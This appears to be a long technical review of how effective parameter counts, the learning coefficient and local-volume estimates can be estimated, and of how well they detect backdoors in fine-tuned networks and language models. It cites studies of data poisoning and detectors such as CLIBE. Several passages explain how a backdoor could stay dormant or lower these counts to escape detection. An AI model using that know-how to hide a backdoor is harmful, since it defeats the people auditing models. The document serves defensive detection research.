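An ellipse with radii of 1 and 100 has an area of about 314. A line from the centre at 45 degrees reaches the edge after a distance of 1.41, and a circle with that radius has an area of only 6.3. Only a line very close to the long axis gives a large estimate. Preconditioning squeezes the long axis and stretches the short one while keeping the area the same. The ellipse becomes a circle with a radius of 10, and every direction gives the correct area.

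Preconditioning does the same thing for a network. It makes flatter directions more likely, then corrects the calculation for the altered odds. For large networks, Scherlis and Belrose find the flatter directions from the running average of each weight's squared gradients that the training method Adam already keeps. This takes almost no extra work for whoever trained the model. Someone who downloads only the finished weights would not normally have these averages and would need another estimate of the curvature.

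Preconditioners can be compared by the size of their volume estimates. The chance of overestimating the volume by *m* orders of magnitude is at most one in 10<sup>*m*</sup>, so a much larger estimate is almost certainly more accurate. In a network with 4,810 weights, preconditioning with the full matrix of second derivatives surprisingly did hardly better than using no preconditioner, while using only the matrix's diagonal did much better. Scherlis and Belrose suggest that the directions that are flattest near the trained weights may not be those in which the region extends furthest.

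The figure of about 1 in 10<sup>360,000,000</sup> given earlier is their estimate for the Pythia model with 31 million parameters. They measured the divergence on 20 passages of text totaling 10,926 tokens. The probability corresponds to about 1.2 billion bits of information, or 39 bits per weight, which is more than the 32 bits that computers commonly use to store a weight. Some of this may be real, because weights that grow large during training are very improbable under the starting distribution. The rest is probably because the method tends to underestimate volumes.

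The estimate also counts only weights that a straight line from the trained network can reach without leaving the permitted region. Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, note this limitation in a simpler version of the method, which uses ordinary volume and counts weights with a training loss below a fixed threshold. The part that straight lines can reach may be much smaller than the full region, which may curve or branch.

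Fan and colleagues trained image classifiers on different amounts of correctly labelled data and measured each one's volume on the same small subset. The classifiers trained on more data occupied smaller volumes and made better predictions on new images, so a small volume is not necessarily a bad sign. Fine-tuning on a large, harmless dataset might therefore produce a lower volume than fine-tuning on a smaller one, which could hide or imitate the effect of a backdoor.

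### Exponent and volume compared

For a small tolerance ε, the volume is approximately a constant times ε raised to the learning coefficient. Lau and colleagues estimate the exponent, while Scherlis and Belrose estimate the whole volume at one tolerance, including the constant. The two measures can rank networks differently. For example, a loss of 1,000,000*w*⁴ has a lower learning coefficient than a loss of *w*², so it counts as simpler by that measure. At a tolerance of 0.01, however, its permitted range of *w* is only 0.02 wide, compared with 0.2 for *w*². Its range is the wider of the two only when the tolerance is below one millionth.

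Taking the tolerance to zero makes the learning coefficient mathematically clean. But a backdoor has to work at a realistic level of precision, so the volume at a realistic tolerance may be more informative about backdoors. That volume depends on the chosen tolerance, however, and rescaling the layers can change it, because a weight that grows from 1 to 10 may become extremely improbable under the starting distribution.

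A backdoor would also affect the learning coefficient and the local volume differently. The learning coefficient rises by 1/2 if the backdoor adds one ordinary direction, as in Manoj and Blum's linear classifier, and the inputs include the trigger. The local volume falls further when the backdoor fixes the weights along that direction more precisely. If the permitted range becomes 1,000 times narrower, the volume also falls by a factor of 1,000, or three orders of magnitude, compared with a total of 360 million orders of magnitude for a small language model.

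In principle, one could recover the learning coefficient by measuring local volumes at several tolerances and calculating how quickly they fall as the tolerance shrinks. Scherlis and Belrose tried this on the Pythia model and on an image classifier with 3.4 million weights. The slope matched *d*/2 for Pythia, or about 15 million, and was similar for the classifier between cutoffs of 0.00001 and 0.01 nats. Because *d*/2 is the exponent for a network in which every weight matters, their version of local volume shows, in this respect, none of the redundancy that the learning coefficient is designed to capture.

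Scherlis and Belrose suggest two possible reasons. Output divergence may be less redundant than training loss, or the starting distribution may limit the flat directions so that they behave like ordinary ones. A third possible reason is the method itself. Suppose a network has 1,000 weights, only ten of which matter, and the divergence is the sum of the squares of the changes to those ten. The true exponent is 5. But a random direction almost always changes the ten weights a little, so the distance to the cutoff is about 10√ε. Raising this to the power of 1,000 gives an exponent of 500, as if every weight mattered. Only a direction that almost perfectly avoids the ten important weights would reveal the extra volume, and random sampling will practically never find one.

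If this third explanation is right, we can learn very little from the slope about how many weights a network uses. The estimates could still help compare two networks with the same architecture, since the important directions affect the distances. Scherlis and Belrose obtained a smaller volume for a poisoned image classifier than for a clean one, and they hope the method will eventually help detect backdoors. But an examiner could not convert a difference in log-volume into a number of new directions.

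Combining the two approaches might give a more trustworthy answer. Scherlis and Belrose propose running a sampler like Lau and colleagues' at a series of temperatures and adding up the results to calculate the volume. This would avoid both the straight-line restriction and the dependence on a few long directions, and it could use output divergence instead of the loss. But it would be much slower. One estimate of the learning coefficient for the largest Pythia model in the compression study already took about 3.5 hours on a high-end graphics processor.

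## How the counts go wrong and how to check them

An estimate that takes a long time to compute can still be inaccurate, and nobody knows a language model's true count to check it against. The errors are easier to understand in problems small enough to have exact answers.

### A jump that derivatives miss

Suppose there are two labels, each a true value plus random noise with variance 1. We have two models with one parameter each. One copies the first label and predicts zero for the second, and the other does the reverse. The fitting procedure keeps the model with the smaller squared error, so it copies the label further from zero and predicts zero for the other. For example, labels of 1.2 and −0.5 give predictions of 1.2 and 0.

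In *Degrees of Freedom for Nonlinear Least Squares Estimation*, Hansen and Sokol (2014) calculate the degrees of freedom when both true values are zero. The covariances then add up to the average square of the copied label. That average would be 1 if the procedure always copied the same label, but it is 1 + 2/π, or about 1.64, because the procedure copies the label with the larger absolute value.

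Suppose a model copies whichever of two labels is farther from zero and predicts 0 for the other. Stein's formula adds up how much each fitted value moves when its own label changes slightly. With labels 1.2 and −0.5, it gives only 1, because a small change to the first label moves its prediction by the same amount and a small change to the second does nothing. But if the second label moves to −1.3, the model copies that label instead, so the second prediction changes from 0 to −1.3 and the first from 1.2 to 0. The predictions jump only where the two labels are equally far from zero, so a derivative taken at any other pair misses the jump.

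Hansen and Sokol prove that Stein's formula never overestimates the count when the procedure picks the closest available fit. The shortfall is the size of the jumps in the fit as the labels change, weighted by how likely the labels are to land where the jumps occur. There is no shortfall if the set of possible predictions is convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its members, because the closest member then moves smoothly as the labels change. The combined set of predictions from the two small models is not convex, because it contains (1, 0) and (0, 1) but not the halfway point (0.5, 0.5).

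Stein's formula can miss the entire count. If a model can predict only −1 or 1 for a single label with a true value of zero, a tiny change in the label doesn't change the prediction, so the formula gives 0. The true count is about 0.80. Some other non-convex sets cause no shortfall. If the predictions have to lie on a circle, the closest fit jumps only when the labels are exactly at the centre, and a single point is too small to affect the count.

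*Topological properties of the set of functions generated by neural networks* (2018) proves that the set of functions a fixed-size network can represent is not convex, except possibly when its units compute polynomials. For ReLUs and the standard S-shaped unit, the set stays non-convex even after adding every function within any fixed distance of it. However, degrees of freedom depend only on the predictions for the training examples. A network that can fit any labels can produce every combination of these predictions, and the set of all combinations is convex. The bias should therefore matter most for networks that cannot fit every set of labels. The theorem also assumes that training finds the closest fit, which it doesn't always do.

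The size of the bias seems to depend on whether the procedure searches among separate alternatives. Hansen and Sokol simulated 1,000 datasets from a system of ten linear differential equations with 28 nonzero coefficients out of a possible 100. When they limited the total size of the coefficients, Stein's formula was almost unbiased. When they instead added coefficients one at a time, always choosing the one that reduced the error most, its estimates were much too low. This led them to prefer models with about 37 coefficients, although models with about 28 predicted best.

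Statisticians have corrections for some searches of this kind. Tibshirani (2014), in *Degrees of Freedom and Model Search*, calls the extra part "search degrees of freedom" and derives it exactly for choosing the best subset of uncorrelated predictors. Mikkelsen and Hansen (2016), in *Degrees of Freedom for Piecewise Lipschitz Estimators*, propose estimates that include the jumps for two methods of selecting variables. These corrections are for regression, so they don't apply directly to a fine-tuned network.

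The same problem affects Gao and Jojic's method, which retrains a network only once after changing its labels by about 0.00001. In the example with two labels, fewer than one run in 100,000 would cross a jump, and that run would give a count on the order of 100,000. The average over all possible runs is right, but nearly every run gives 1. Flipping whole labels, as Zhou and Landsittel do, is more likely to cross such jumps. Moody's count also misses the jumps because it is calculated from derivatives at one trained network.

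### Thousands of degrees of freedom from two parameters

Even a perfect estimate of the degrees of freedom can be a poor guide to complexity. In *Effective Degrees of Freedom*, Janson, Fithian and Hastie use the same pair of models but set both true values to 10,000, keeping the noise variance at 1. Over 100,000 simulated datasets, they estimate about 5,630 degrees of freedom, with a standard error of 26.

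The count is so high because a tiny change in the labels can switch the model between two very different fits. Labels of 10,000.3 and 9,999.8 give predictions of 10,000.3 and 0. Raising the second label by 1 changes the predictions to 0 and 10,000.8. The count is about 0.56 times the size of the true values, so it has no upper limit, while Stein's formula gives 1 however large those values are.

If one true value is 10,000 and the other is zero, the choice almost never flips and the true count is close to 1. The model and its parameters are the same in both cases. The paper proves that any closed non-convex set of predictions has some true values for which the count grows without limit as the noise shrinks.

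Even at 5,630, the count correctly measures how much the training error understates the error on new labels. The gap is about 11,300, or twice the degrees of freedom. The total squared error in this example is about 100 million, because the procedure always predicts zero for one label, so the gap is only about 0.01% of the error. The count is large because it measures the gap in units of the noise variance, which is 1.

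A less artificial example in the paper uses 50 observations and 15 predictors. The count for the best subset of predictors was above 15 at several subset sizes, although using all 15 predictors gives a count of exactly 15. The researchers tried a few simulated datasets before finding one that showed this clearly, so it may not be typical. They also note that ridge regression, which has no jumps, can have more degrees of freedom under a tighter constraint, although its count cannot exceed the number of dimensions.

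These examples show two separate problems. The first is estimation error, as when Stein's formula gives 1 and the true value is 1.64, and a better estimator could fix it. The second is that the true count can be far larger than the number of parameters. It is 5,630 for a choice between two one-parameter models, and a better estimator would give the same number. A fine-tuning run could have the second problem if it contains barely enough poisoned examples for the model to learn the trigger. Changing a few labels might then decide whether the whole backdoor appears, which would make the count very high. With more poisoned examples, the backdoor would be more reliable and the count could be lower.

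### Testing samplers on networks with known answers

The samplers for the learning coefficient lack a convergence guarantee partly because many proofs require the slope of the loss to change at most in proportion to the change in the weights. Hitchcock and Hoogland show that this condition fails for any deep linear network with more than one layer. The loss of a network with *N* layers has terms of degree 2*N* in the weights, so its slope grows too quickly.

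Hitchcock and Hoogland tested samplers on networks with known coefficients. They chose a random number of layers and a random width, then built weights that solved a simple task perfectly. They rotated and stretched the layers to make the weights look less artificial without changing the coefficient. They ran each sampler for 50,000 steps from those weights and used the last tenth of the run for the estimate. They compared each estimate with the exact coefficient of the solution they were testing, whereas an earlier test by Lau and colleagues had used the lowest coefficient that any perfect solution of the task could have.

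They used two kinds of solution, which they call special and generic. A special point is one where the solution is as redundant as possible. In the earlier network with two weights, *a* and *b*, the perfect solutions form a cross, and the point *a* = *b* = 0, where the arms meet, is special. A typical point on one arm, such as *a* = 0 and *b* = 1, is less redundant. Generic solutions are drawn more broadly.

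The samplers were a plain version of the method described earlier, two versions that adapt the step size for each weight (based on the training methods RMSProp and Adam), and two that use momentum. On networks with up to about 10,000 parameters, the samplers' errors depended on the kind of solution.

| Sampler | Generic, less redundant solutions | Special, most redundant solutions |
| --- | --- | --- |
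| Plain | Accurate | Too low |
| RMSProp and Adam versions | Too high | About right or slightly too high |
| Two momentum versions | Accurate | Similar accuracy, but more scattered |

For all five samplers, estimates varied more at special points. Hitchcock and Hoogland have no explanation for the overestimates at generic ones.

The ranking changed in larger networks. With 10 million parameters, every sampler had an average error of zero at some step size, but many runs of the plain sampler broke down numerically at those step sizes. The RMSProp and Adam versions were accurate over a wider range of step sizes and were still the best at 100 million parameters, though by a smaller margin. All the tests above about 10,000 parameters used special points, because calculating a generic solution's exact coefficient takes too long in a large network. It is therefore unknown whether the two adaptive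 samplers also overestimate generic solutions at that scale. This matters for a fine-tuned language model, which is unlikely to be at the most redundant solution possible.

An examiner may care more about which of two networks has the higher coefficient than about either value, so Hitchcock and Hoogland measured how often the estimates ordered pairs of networks correctly. In the larger networks, the RMSProp and Adam versions ordered more pairs correctly than the other samplers across a wider range of step sizes. They also began to order pairs well at smaller step sizes than they needed for accurate values. These results are encouraging, but the pairs were easy to order. Networks in the largest class had 2 to 40 layers and widths of 500 to 3,000, so their true coefficients could differ enormously. A backdoor that adds a few directions would be a much harder test.

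Deep linear networks also lack some of the flatness that real networks can have. Their coefficient is always half the number of directions that lead away from the set of perfect solutions. A weight that affects the loss as *w*⁴ has one such direction but a coefficient of only 1/4.

Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, provide a known answer for a nonlinear network, which has one hidden layer whose units square their input. With *K* hidden units, *d* inputs and *p* outputs, the coefficient of a typical solution is

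*K*(*d* + *p* − 1)/2

until the network has enough units to represent every function of this type. Each unit has *d* + *p* weights, but one is redundant, because multiplying the incoming weights by 10 and dividing the outgoing ones by 100 changes nothing. A network with ten inputs, five outputs and four units has 60 weights and a coefficient of 28, or 56 effective parameters. This adds a nonlinear test case, although it still doesn't include weights that behave like *w*⁴.

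### Why estimates of local volume are almost always too low

The simplest estimator of local volume gives estimates that are far too low in practice, even though it is unbiased (its average over all possible random directions is exactly right). Scherlis and Belrose compare the problem to measuring a pancake by the distance from its centre to its surface in random directions. Most directions exit through the top or bottom, where the distance is short, and in many dimensions practically all of them do.

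Consider a region with 1,000 dimensions, half of which have a radius of 1 and half a radius of 100. The volume depends on the geometric mean of the radii, which is 10. A typical random direction is spread almost evenly over all the axes, and its distance *r* to the edge satisfies

1/*r*² = average of 1/*R*²

where *R* is the radius along each axis. This gives a distance of only about 1.41. The error is a factor of about seven for every dimension, so a typical estimate of the volume is about 850 orders of magnitude too low.

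The average is still correct because of extremely rare directions that have almost no length along the thin axes. In this example, the directions that contribute most to the average have about one part in 10,000 of their squared length along those axes, compared with half for a typical direction. The chance of drawing one of these rare directions is roughly one in 10<sup>850</sup>, so even a million samples will almost certainly include none.

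The spread between samples does not reveal the size of the error either. If λ stands for 1/*R*² along each axis, which is proportional to the curvature, the variance of the logarithm of a single volume estimate is approximately

*n*²/(2(*n* + 2)) × (variance of λ)/(average of λ)²

for *n* dimensions. Scherlis and Belrose print this with an additional factor of *n*, but the step before it in their derivation gives the version here. For the region with 1,000 dimensions, the standard deviation is about ten orders of magnitude. Repeated estimates would therefore agree with one another to within a few tens of orders of magnitude, while all of them were about 850 too low.

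The formula also explains why preconditioning helps: it makes the curvatures more equal, and the variance would be zero if they were all the same. For the small Pythia language model, preconditioning raised the estimate to several standard deviations above most of those made without it, so taking more samples would not have had the same effect. But the preconditioners that work for large networks adjust each weight separately. They can't correct for wide directions that involve many weights, or for a region that isn't shaped like an ellipsoid, so the improved estimate is still probably too low.

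Sometimes a sample does fall along a rare direction. In the experiment with two image classifiers, one trained normally and one trained to perform badly on held-out images, a single sample dominated the plain estimate for the normal network and raised it nearly to the level of the preconditioned estimates. Sampling such a direction for only one of two networks can therefore create a large difference in estimated volume or hide a real one.

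### When the bias cancels

A bias that is the same before and after fine-tuning disappears when an examiner subtracts one count from the other. If both estimates are 50 too low, the difference is still correct. A constant percentage error has only a small effect on the difference. If the true coefficients are 1,000 and 1,010 and both estimates are 10% too low, the estimates are 900 and 909, and the difference is 9 instead of 10.

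Biases that depend on redundancy are more worrying, because fine-tuning can change how redundant a network is. Hitchcock and Hoogland list several ways weights become redundant. If a ReLU never activates on the data, its outgoing weights can take any value without affecting the output, and its incoming weights can vary as long as the unit stays off. If two units have identical incoming weights, only the sum of their outgoing weights matters. Both harmless fine-tuning and a backdoor could activate a dead unit or make two identical units different.

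Suppose a sampler's estimates are 10% too low for highly redundant networks and accurate for others. If fine-tuning made a network less redundant in some ways and more in others, so that its true coefficient stayed at 1,000, the estimate could still rise from 900 to 1,000, which would look like 100 units of new complexity. These numbers are invented, but the plain sampler's errors in the benchmark followed this pattern.

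For local volume, the bias can hide a real change or reverse it. If fine-tuning reduces the radius of one wide direction in the earlier 1,000-dimensional region from 100 to 1, the true volume falls by two orders of magnitude, but the typical plain estimate falls by only 0.43 orders. If fine-tuning also widened each of the 500 thin directions by 0.2%, the true volume would still fall by about 1.6 orders of magnitude, but the typical estimate would rise by about 0.4 orders. An examiner would conclude that the network had become simpler when it had become more complex. Using the same random directions for both networks would reduce the random error but would not correct this bias.

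Cai found such a reversal in the estimator based on the variance of sampled losses. In five training runs of a small digit classifier, the raw estimate fell between epochs 40 and 100 every time. After Cai subtracted the noise from using different batches of examples, the estimate reached a low point partway through training and then rose. The noise had changed during training, so it did not cancel when Cai compared the estimates at the two epochs.

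Comparing the suspect model with a matched benign fine-tune should cancel more of the bias, because both have probably activated dead units and separated identical ones to a similar extent. But the backdoor itself may change redundancy, and no control can remove the resulting bias.

### Checks before trusting a difference

These checks begin with the cheapest test of the method and then move to the networks under examination.

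1. **Models with known answers.** The sampler should first recover the coefficient of 1/2 for a loss of *u*², then handle *u*²*v*², which Cai also uses. For the second loss, even a perfect sampler gives slightly less than the theoretical 1/2 at any practical temperature. Deep linear networks and the squared-unit networks of Cullen and colleagues come next. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025), which traces how training examples affect a network over time, used the known coefficients of a deep linear network to narrow down its sampler settings. For detecting backdoors, the most useful test would be a pair of networks whose true coefficients differ by a small, known amount. A method that can't recover a difference of ten there is unlikely to find one in a language model.

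2. **A range of step sizes.** The estimate should stay roughly constant over a range of step sizes, and both networks should be within that range at the setting used for the comparison. Lau and colleagues had to reduce the step size 25-fold as their test networks grew from 1,000 to 100 million parameters, and networks of similar size still differed in what they could tolerate. Some failures are obvious. The RMSProp version gives estimates far above half the number of parameters, which is the theoretical maximum, or stops producing numbers at all. The plain sampler is riskier because Hitchcock and Hoogland found that it could return plausible but wrong values when the steps were too large.

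3. **Repeated chains.** A chain is one complete run of the sampler. Hitchcock and Hoogland used one chain per estimate so that they could test more networks, but an examiner with two particular networks needs several for each. The examiner should also report how many failed. Lau and colleagues removed negative and failed estimates by hand in their image-classifier experiments, where these were rare. If one of the two networks fails more often, removing its failures can bias the comparison. Agreement between chains shows only that the random error is small, since every chain can be wrong in the same direction.

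4. **Several cutoffs.** For local volume, a real difference should not depend on one particular choice of how much the outputs may change. Scherlis and Belrose varied the cutoff over several orders of magnitude and found that their preconditioner began to fail at very high values, where it gave smaller volumes than the plain method. It failed sooner for the image classifiers than for the language model. They also report the plain estimate beside the preconditioned one, in case the preconditioner suits one network better than the other. For the learning coefficient, the equivalent check is to vary the pull towards the trained weights. Cai did this at four strengths, and the fall and later rise appeared in 19 of 20 combinations of run and strength.

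5. **Numerical precision.** At a cutoff of 0.000001 nats, the estimated volume of the badly trained image classifier suddenly collapsed. This looked like a dramatic increase in complexity, but Scherlis and Belrose traced it to rounding errors that stopped the search for the edge of the region from settling. Ordinary 32-bit arithmetic stores a log-probability of around −10 only to the nearest millionth, so a cutoff that small is at the limit of what it can resolve. Repeating the measurement in higher precision, or at a slightly larger cutoff, would show whether such a collapse is real.

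## Choosing the inputs on which to measure

An estimate can pass all of these checks and still miss a backdoor, because curvature, the learning coefficient and local volume all describe how a network behaves on a particular set of inputs. The same weights can therefore give different counts on different data. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (Wang, Hoogland and colleagues, 2024) showed this in a small language model with two attention layers. It estimated each attention head's learning coefficient by letting only that head's weights vary. Two heads that help the model continue repeated sequences had almost the same coefficient on general text, but on computer code one had a much higher coefficient than the other. Further tests confirmed that the head with the higher coefficient was more involved in predicting punctuation and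 special characters.

### A unit that responds only to the trigger

Suppose fine-tuning adds one ReLU unit to a network. The unit outputs 1 if the input contains the trigger and 0 otherwise, and an outgoing weight *v* connects it to the network's output. On a clean input, without the trigger, changing *v* has no effect because *v* multiplies zero. Small changes to the incoming weights have no effect either, because the unit stays off. The derivatives of the network's output with respect to this unit's weights are therefore all zero on clean inputs, and the unit adds nothing to the curvature count.

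On a triggered input, the derivative of the output with respect to *v* is 1. With a squared-error loss summed over the inputs, each triggered input adds 1² = 1 to the curvature along *v*. If a share *p* of 10,000 inputs contains the trigger and the prior strength is 1, this direction adds

10,000*p*/(10,000*p* + 1)

effective parameters.

| Share of inputs with the trigger | Curvature | Effective parameters added |
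| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 100 | 0.99 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| None | 0 | 0 |

The figure for 1 in 100,000 is scaled down from a larger dataset to 10,000 inputs. About nine in ten actual samples of 10,000 would contain no triggered input and give exactly zero.

Real triggers can be this rare. The 250 poisoned documents in the experiments by Souly and colleagues made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. If the same shares of 10,000 inputs contained the trigger, the unit would add 0.26 and 0.016 effective parameters, respectively. The backdoor worked in both models, and the second figure is lower only because the largest model was trained on more clean text.

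The learning coefficient has the same blind spot, because it too counts unused directions as zero.

Measuring on triggered inputs may still miss the added capacity, because language models and image classifiers output probabilities, and their curvature shrinks as they become more certain. For a choice between two answers, the squared derivative is multiplied by *q*(1 − *q*), where *q* is the probability of the preferred answer. If the backdoor raises *q* to 0.9999, 100 triggered inputs add only 0.01 effective parameters, instead of the 0.99 they would add without this factor.

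This may help explain an odd result in *BackdoorBench* (2024), a benchmark of backdoor attacks and defences that measured curvature separately on clean and triggered images. For several attacks that use the same trigger on every image, the loss was flatter on triggered images than on clean ones. The loss on triggered images could be very sharp when the trigger varied from image to image, and also for BadNets, which uses a small fixed patch.

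Granziol and Flynn (2025) argue in *A Linear Approach to Data Poisoning* that curvature with respect to the weights cannot measure poisoning at all. They show that in linear regression, poisoning a small share of the data changes the largest eigenvalues by an amount at most proportional to that share. In a simple classifier of handwritten digits, the largest eigenvalue rose only slightly. They recommend measuring curvature with respect to the inputs instead. But their argument concerns eigenvalues that stand out from the rest, and the effective parameter count also includes directions whose eigenvalues do not. For example, a direction with a curvature of 100 adds 0.99 to the count, even though it would be easy to overlook among eigenvalues in the thousands.

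### When fine-tuning lowers the count

Fine-tuning can install a backdoor while lowering the effective parameter count on clean inputs. Suppose the base model has ten ReLUs, each active on 500 of 10,000 clean inputs and each responsible for a separate direction with a curvature of 500. Together they add 9.98 effective parameters. Fine-tuning then turns all ten into trigger detectors that are off on every clean input, and units that were already in use now compute what these ten did before. The clean count falls by about ten, so the model looks simpler although it has gained a hidden behaviour. If the stated task also adds ten new directions, the count stays the same.

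Harmless fine-tuning can have a similar effect. A model trained to answer only in English, for example, might stop using some of the units it used for French. A fall in the count, like a rise, is therefore not specific to backdoors.

The base model may also be the one with the backdoor. *Efficient Backdoor Removal Through Natural Gradient Fine-tuning* (Karim, Al Arafat et al., 2023) reports largest eigenvalues between 564 and 716 on clean training images for image classifiers with four different backdoors. Further training of the whole network on a small clean dataset reduced these to between 2.3 and 4.7, and the attack success rate fell from 100% to less than 5%. Someone who compared the networks before and after this harmless training would see a large fall in curvature. The fall in the count could be much smaller, because with a prior strength of 1, a direction whose curvature drops from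 564 to 2.3 still contributes 0.70, down from 0.998.

*BackdoorBench* found instead that most backdoored networks were fairly flat on clean images, even though it used the same architecture, dataset and share of poisoned images (10%). The exception was the network backdoored with WaNet, an attack that slightly warps the image. That network's largest eigenvalue was 176.

The choice of inputs may partly explain the disagreement. The 2023 paper specifies clean training images, but a follow-up, *Fisher Information guided Purification against Backdoor Attacks* by Karim, Al Arafat and colleagues (2024), refers only to "the training samples". The follow-up's theoretical argument covers both clean and poisoned samples with their correct labels. A backdoored network misclassifies triggered images, so including even a few of them with correct labels could greatly increase the curvature. Until somebody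 resolves the disagreement, high curvature on clean images is weak evidence of a backdoor.

### What can make dormant computation visible

The ReLU in the example is completely off on clean inputs, but many language models use smooth activation functions, such as GELU and SiLU, that are not completely off over any range of inputs. If the total input to a unit is −3, a ReLU outputs 0, GELU about −0.004 and SiLU about −0.14. If the unit had this output on all 10,000 clean inputs, its outgoing weight could add at most 0.14 effective parameters with GELU and 0.995 with SiLU. At a total input of −10, even SiLU would add only 0.002.

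These figures are upper limits because the leak adds a new direction only if it varies between inputs in a way that the other weights cannot reproduce. If the unit's output is the same on every clean input, changing its outgoing weight only adds a constant to the network's output, which other weights can usually do already.

A backdoor may also share weights with the model's normal behaviour, which could be why Scherlis and Belrose's poisoned image network looked more complex on clean data. Further training on clean data is one way to test for sharing. Weights with zero derivatives on clean inputs get no gradient from the training loss, so a fully dormant backdoor should remain intact unless weight decay slowly shrinks its weights.

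Xu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *BAN*, tried such training on image classifiers with five kinds of backdoor. It reduced WaNet's success rate from 99% to 1%, but Blend, which mixes a faint picture into the image, still succeeded almost 100% of the time. WaNet therefore probably shares weights with normal behaviour, which fits its high curvature on clean images in *BackdoorBench*. Blend looks closer to dormant. It isn't completely dormant, because Karim and colleagues (2023) reduced its success rate to 5% by training for longer.

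Sharing weights can affect the count only if clean inputs do not determine those weights. A direction with a curvature of 100 on clean inputs already contributes 0.99 to the count, so a backdoor that relies on that direction can add at most 0.01.

Larger changes to the weights can also switch on a dormant unit. The curvature count describes infinitesimal changes, but samplers and local-volume estimates move the weights by a finite distance. Suppose a unit has 4,096 incoming weights, each receiving a signal of size 1, and its total input on a clean example is 3 below the level at which it activates. The compression study of the Pythia models used a pull towards the trained weights of strength 300, at which a weight that does not affect the loss varies with a standard deviation of about 0.058. Over 4,096 weights, this gives the total input a standard deviation of about 3.7, enough to switch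 the unit on in about a fifth of samples.

The same random changes would also switch on harmless dormant units and disturb the rest of the network. In *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) found that standard settings moved each weight in a billion-parameter Pythia model by several times its own size and changed the model's predictions. A pull strong enough to preserve the predictions dominated the estimate, which then no longer reflected the data. Random changes can therefore reach dormant computation, but they are a poor way to single out a backdoor.

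### Activating a backdoor through the weights

Deliberately chosen changes work better. *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models* (2021) reports that changing the weights to increase the loss on clean images can produce the backdoor behaviour without the trigger. Xu and colleagues used this idea to build a detector for image classifiers. It searches for small weight changes that cause errors on clean images, then checks whether the errors are concentrated on one label. Repeated searches gave inconsistent results, so they added a step to separate the backdoor's features from the normal ones. On one standard dataset, the detector classified 97% of networks correctly on average and raised no false alarms on 60 clean ones.

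Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *CLIBE*, developed a related method for language classifiers. Their main targets were backdoors without a fixed trigger phrase. The trigger could be a poetic style, an unusual sentence structure or a continuation written by a language model. CLIBE works as follows:

1. Collect ordinary texts that the suspect model classifies confidently. The examiner does not need the training data or the trigger.
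2. Choose two labels, such as "toxic" and "non-toxic". Using up to 80 texts with the first label, search for a limited change to three weight matrices in one attention layer that makes the model give them the second label.
3. Apply the changed weights to other texts with the first label, and measure how strongly the model prefers the second label for each.
4. Repeat for every pair of labels. Flag the model if, for any pair, these preferences are unusually similar from text to text.

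In a benign model, the change tends to work on the 80 texts but have scattered effects on others, whereas in a backdoored model it can activate a mechanism that already pushes many different texts towards one label. Zeng and colleagues also prove, for a simplified network, that a small weight change can cause this error in a backdoored model but not in a benign one.

The tests of CLIBE covered 1,080 backdoored and 960 benign models. For backdoors that worked on texts with any original label, the AUROC ranged from 0.905 to 1 across 24 combinations of trigger type, dataset and architecture. In each combination, CLIBE detected 75% to 100% of the backdoored models and wrongly flagged at most 10% of the benign ones. It was less reliable when the trigger worked only on texts with one original label. For sentence-structure triggers of this kind, it detected 58% of the backdoored models, with an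 AUROC of 0.758.

The best evidence that Zeng and colleagues' weight changes matter is a comparison on news classifiers. With unchanged weights, the backdoored models looked almost normal on clean text, and the measurement caught 3% to 38% of them, depending on the trigger and architecture. It caught 80% to 100% after the weights were changed.

CLIBE also worked when an attacker tried to confine the backdoor to the layers before the one CLIBE changes, catching all 20 of these models with a false alarm rate of 5%. Zeng and colleagues explain that the backdoor still slightly affected the internal activity on texts without the trigger. This supports the idea that backdoors in real networks are often less dormant than the ReLU in the example.

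Zeng and colleagues then scanned 49 popular models from Hugging Face and flagged three. Two behaved almost normally when tested with triggers. The third, a toxicity classifier with more than 190,000 downloads in a month, misclassified 96% of texts with machine-written continuations. This looks like a real backdoor, although a classifier could also have this weakness by accident.

CLIBE searches for changes that produce a particular output, whereas local-volume estimates use random directions. CLIBE is not an effective parameter count, and its success does not show that one would work. Zeng and colleagues extended CLIBE to text generators with up to 1.3 billion parameters, but they had to assume that the hidden behaviour was toxic text and use a toxicity classifier to guide the search.

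Activating a backdoor may not raise the curvature either. After the weight changes, ten backdoored models had much smaller Hessian eigenvalues than ten benign ones. An examiner who activated a backdoor by changing the weights might therefore count fewer steep directions than in a benign model.

### Comparing the available inputs

An examiner can still choose the inputs on which to measure an effective parameter count. The table assumes the examiner has also measured benign fine-tunes on the same inputs.

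| Inputs | If the count rises more than in benign fine-tunes | If it does not |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clean held-out examples of the stated task | The model learned the task differently, or a backdoor shares weights with it | A dormant backdoor is still possible |
| The fine-tuning set | Some examples may have taught the model something extra | A large new mechanism is less likely, but a small or very confident one is possible |
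| Broad or random text | The model may respond to a fairly common topic, style or date | A rare trigger is still possible |
| A narrow suspect topic | The topic deserves direct testing | Other topics could still be triggers |

Clean held-out examples are the easiest to obtain and probably the least informative, because attackers design backdoors to leave this behaviour alone.

If the attacker poisoned the fine-tuning data, the fine-tuning set is a better choice because it contains the trigger. The examiner can also divide it by topic or format and measure each part separately. A part that contains most of the poison has fewer unrelated directions, so a small rise in the effective parameter count is easier to notice. Output divergence is a safer measure than the loss because the base model is not at a minimum of the loss on these examples. *BackdoorBench* warns of a similar problem with measuring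 curvature on triggered images after a defence has removed the backdoor.

Broad text is useful mainly for triggers that occur naturally. If one passage in 1,000 mentions a year that activates the backdoor, a sample of 10,000 contains about ten such passages, and the unit in the earlier example adds 0.91 to the effective parameter count. An arbitrary five-token phrase will almost never appear by chance. Random token strings are no more likely to contain one, and they may activate many harmless units that ordinary text leaves inactive. CLIBE depends less on the choice of text because it activates the backdoor through the weights. It worked about as well with texts written by ChatGPT as with passages from Wikipedia.

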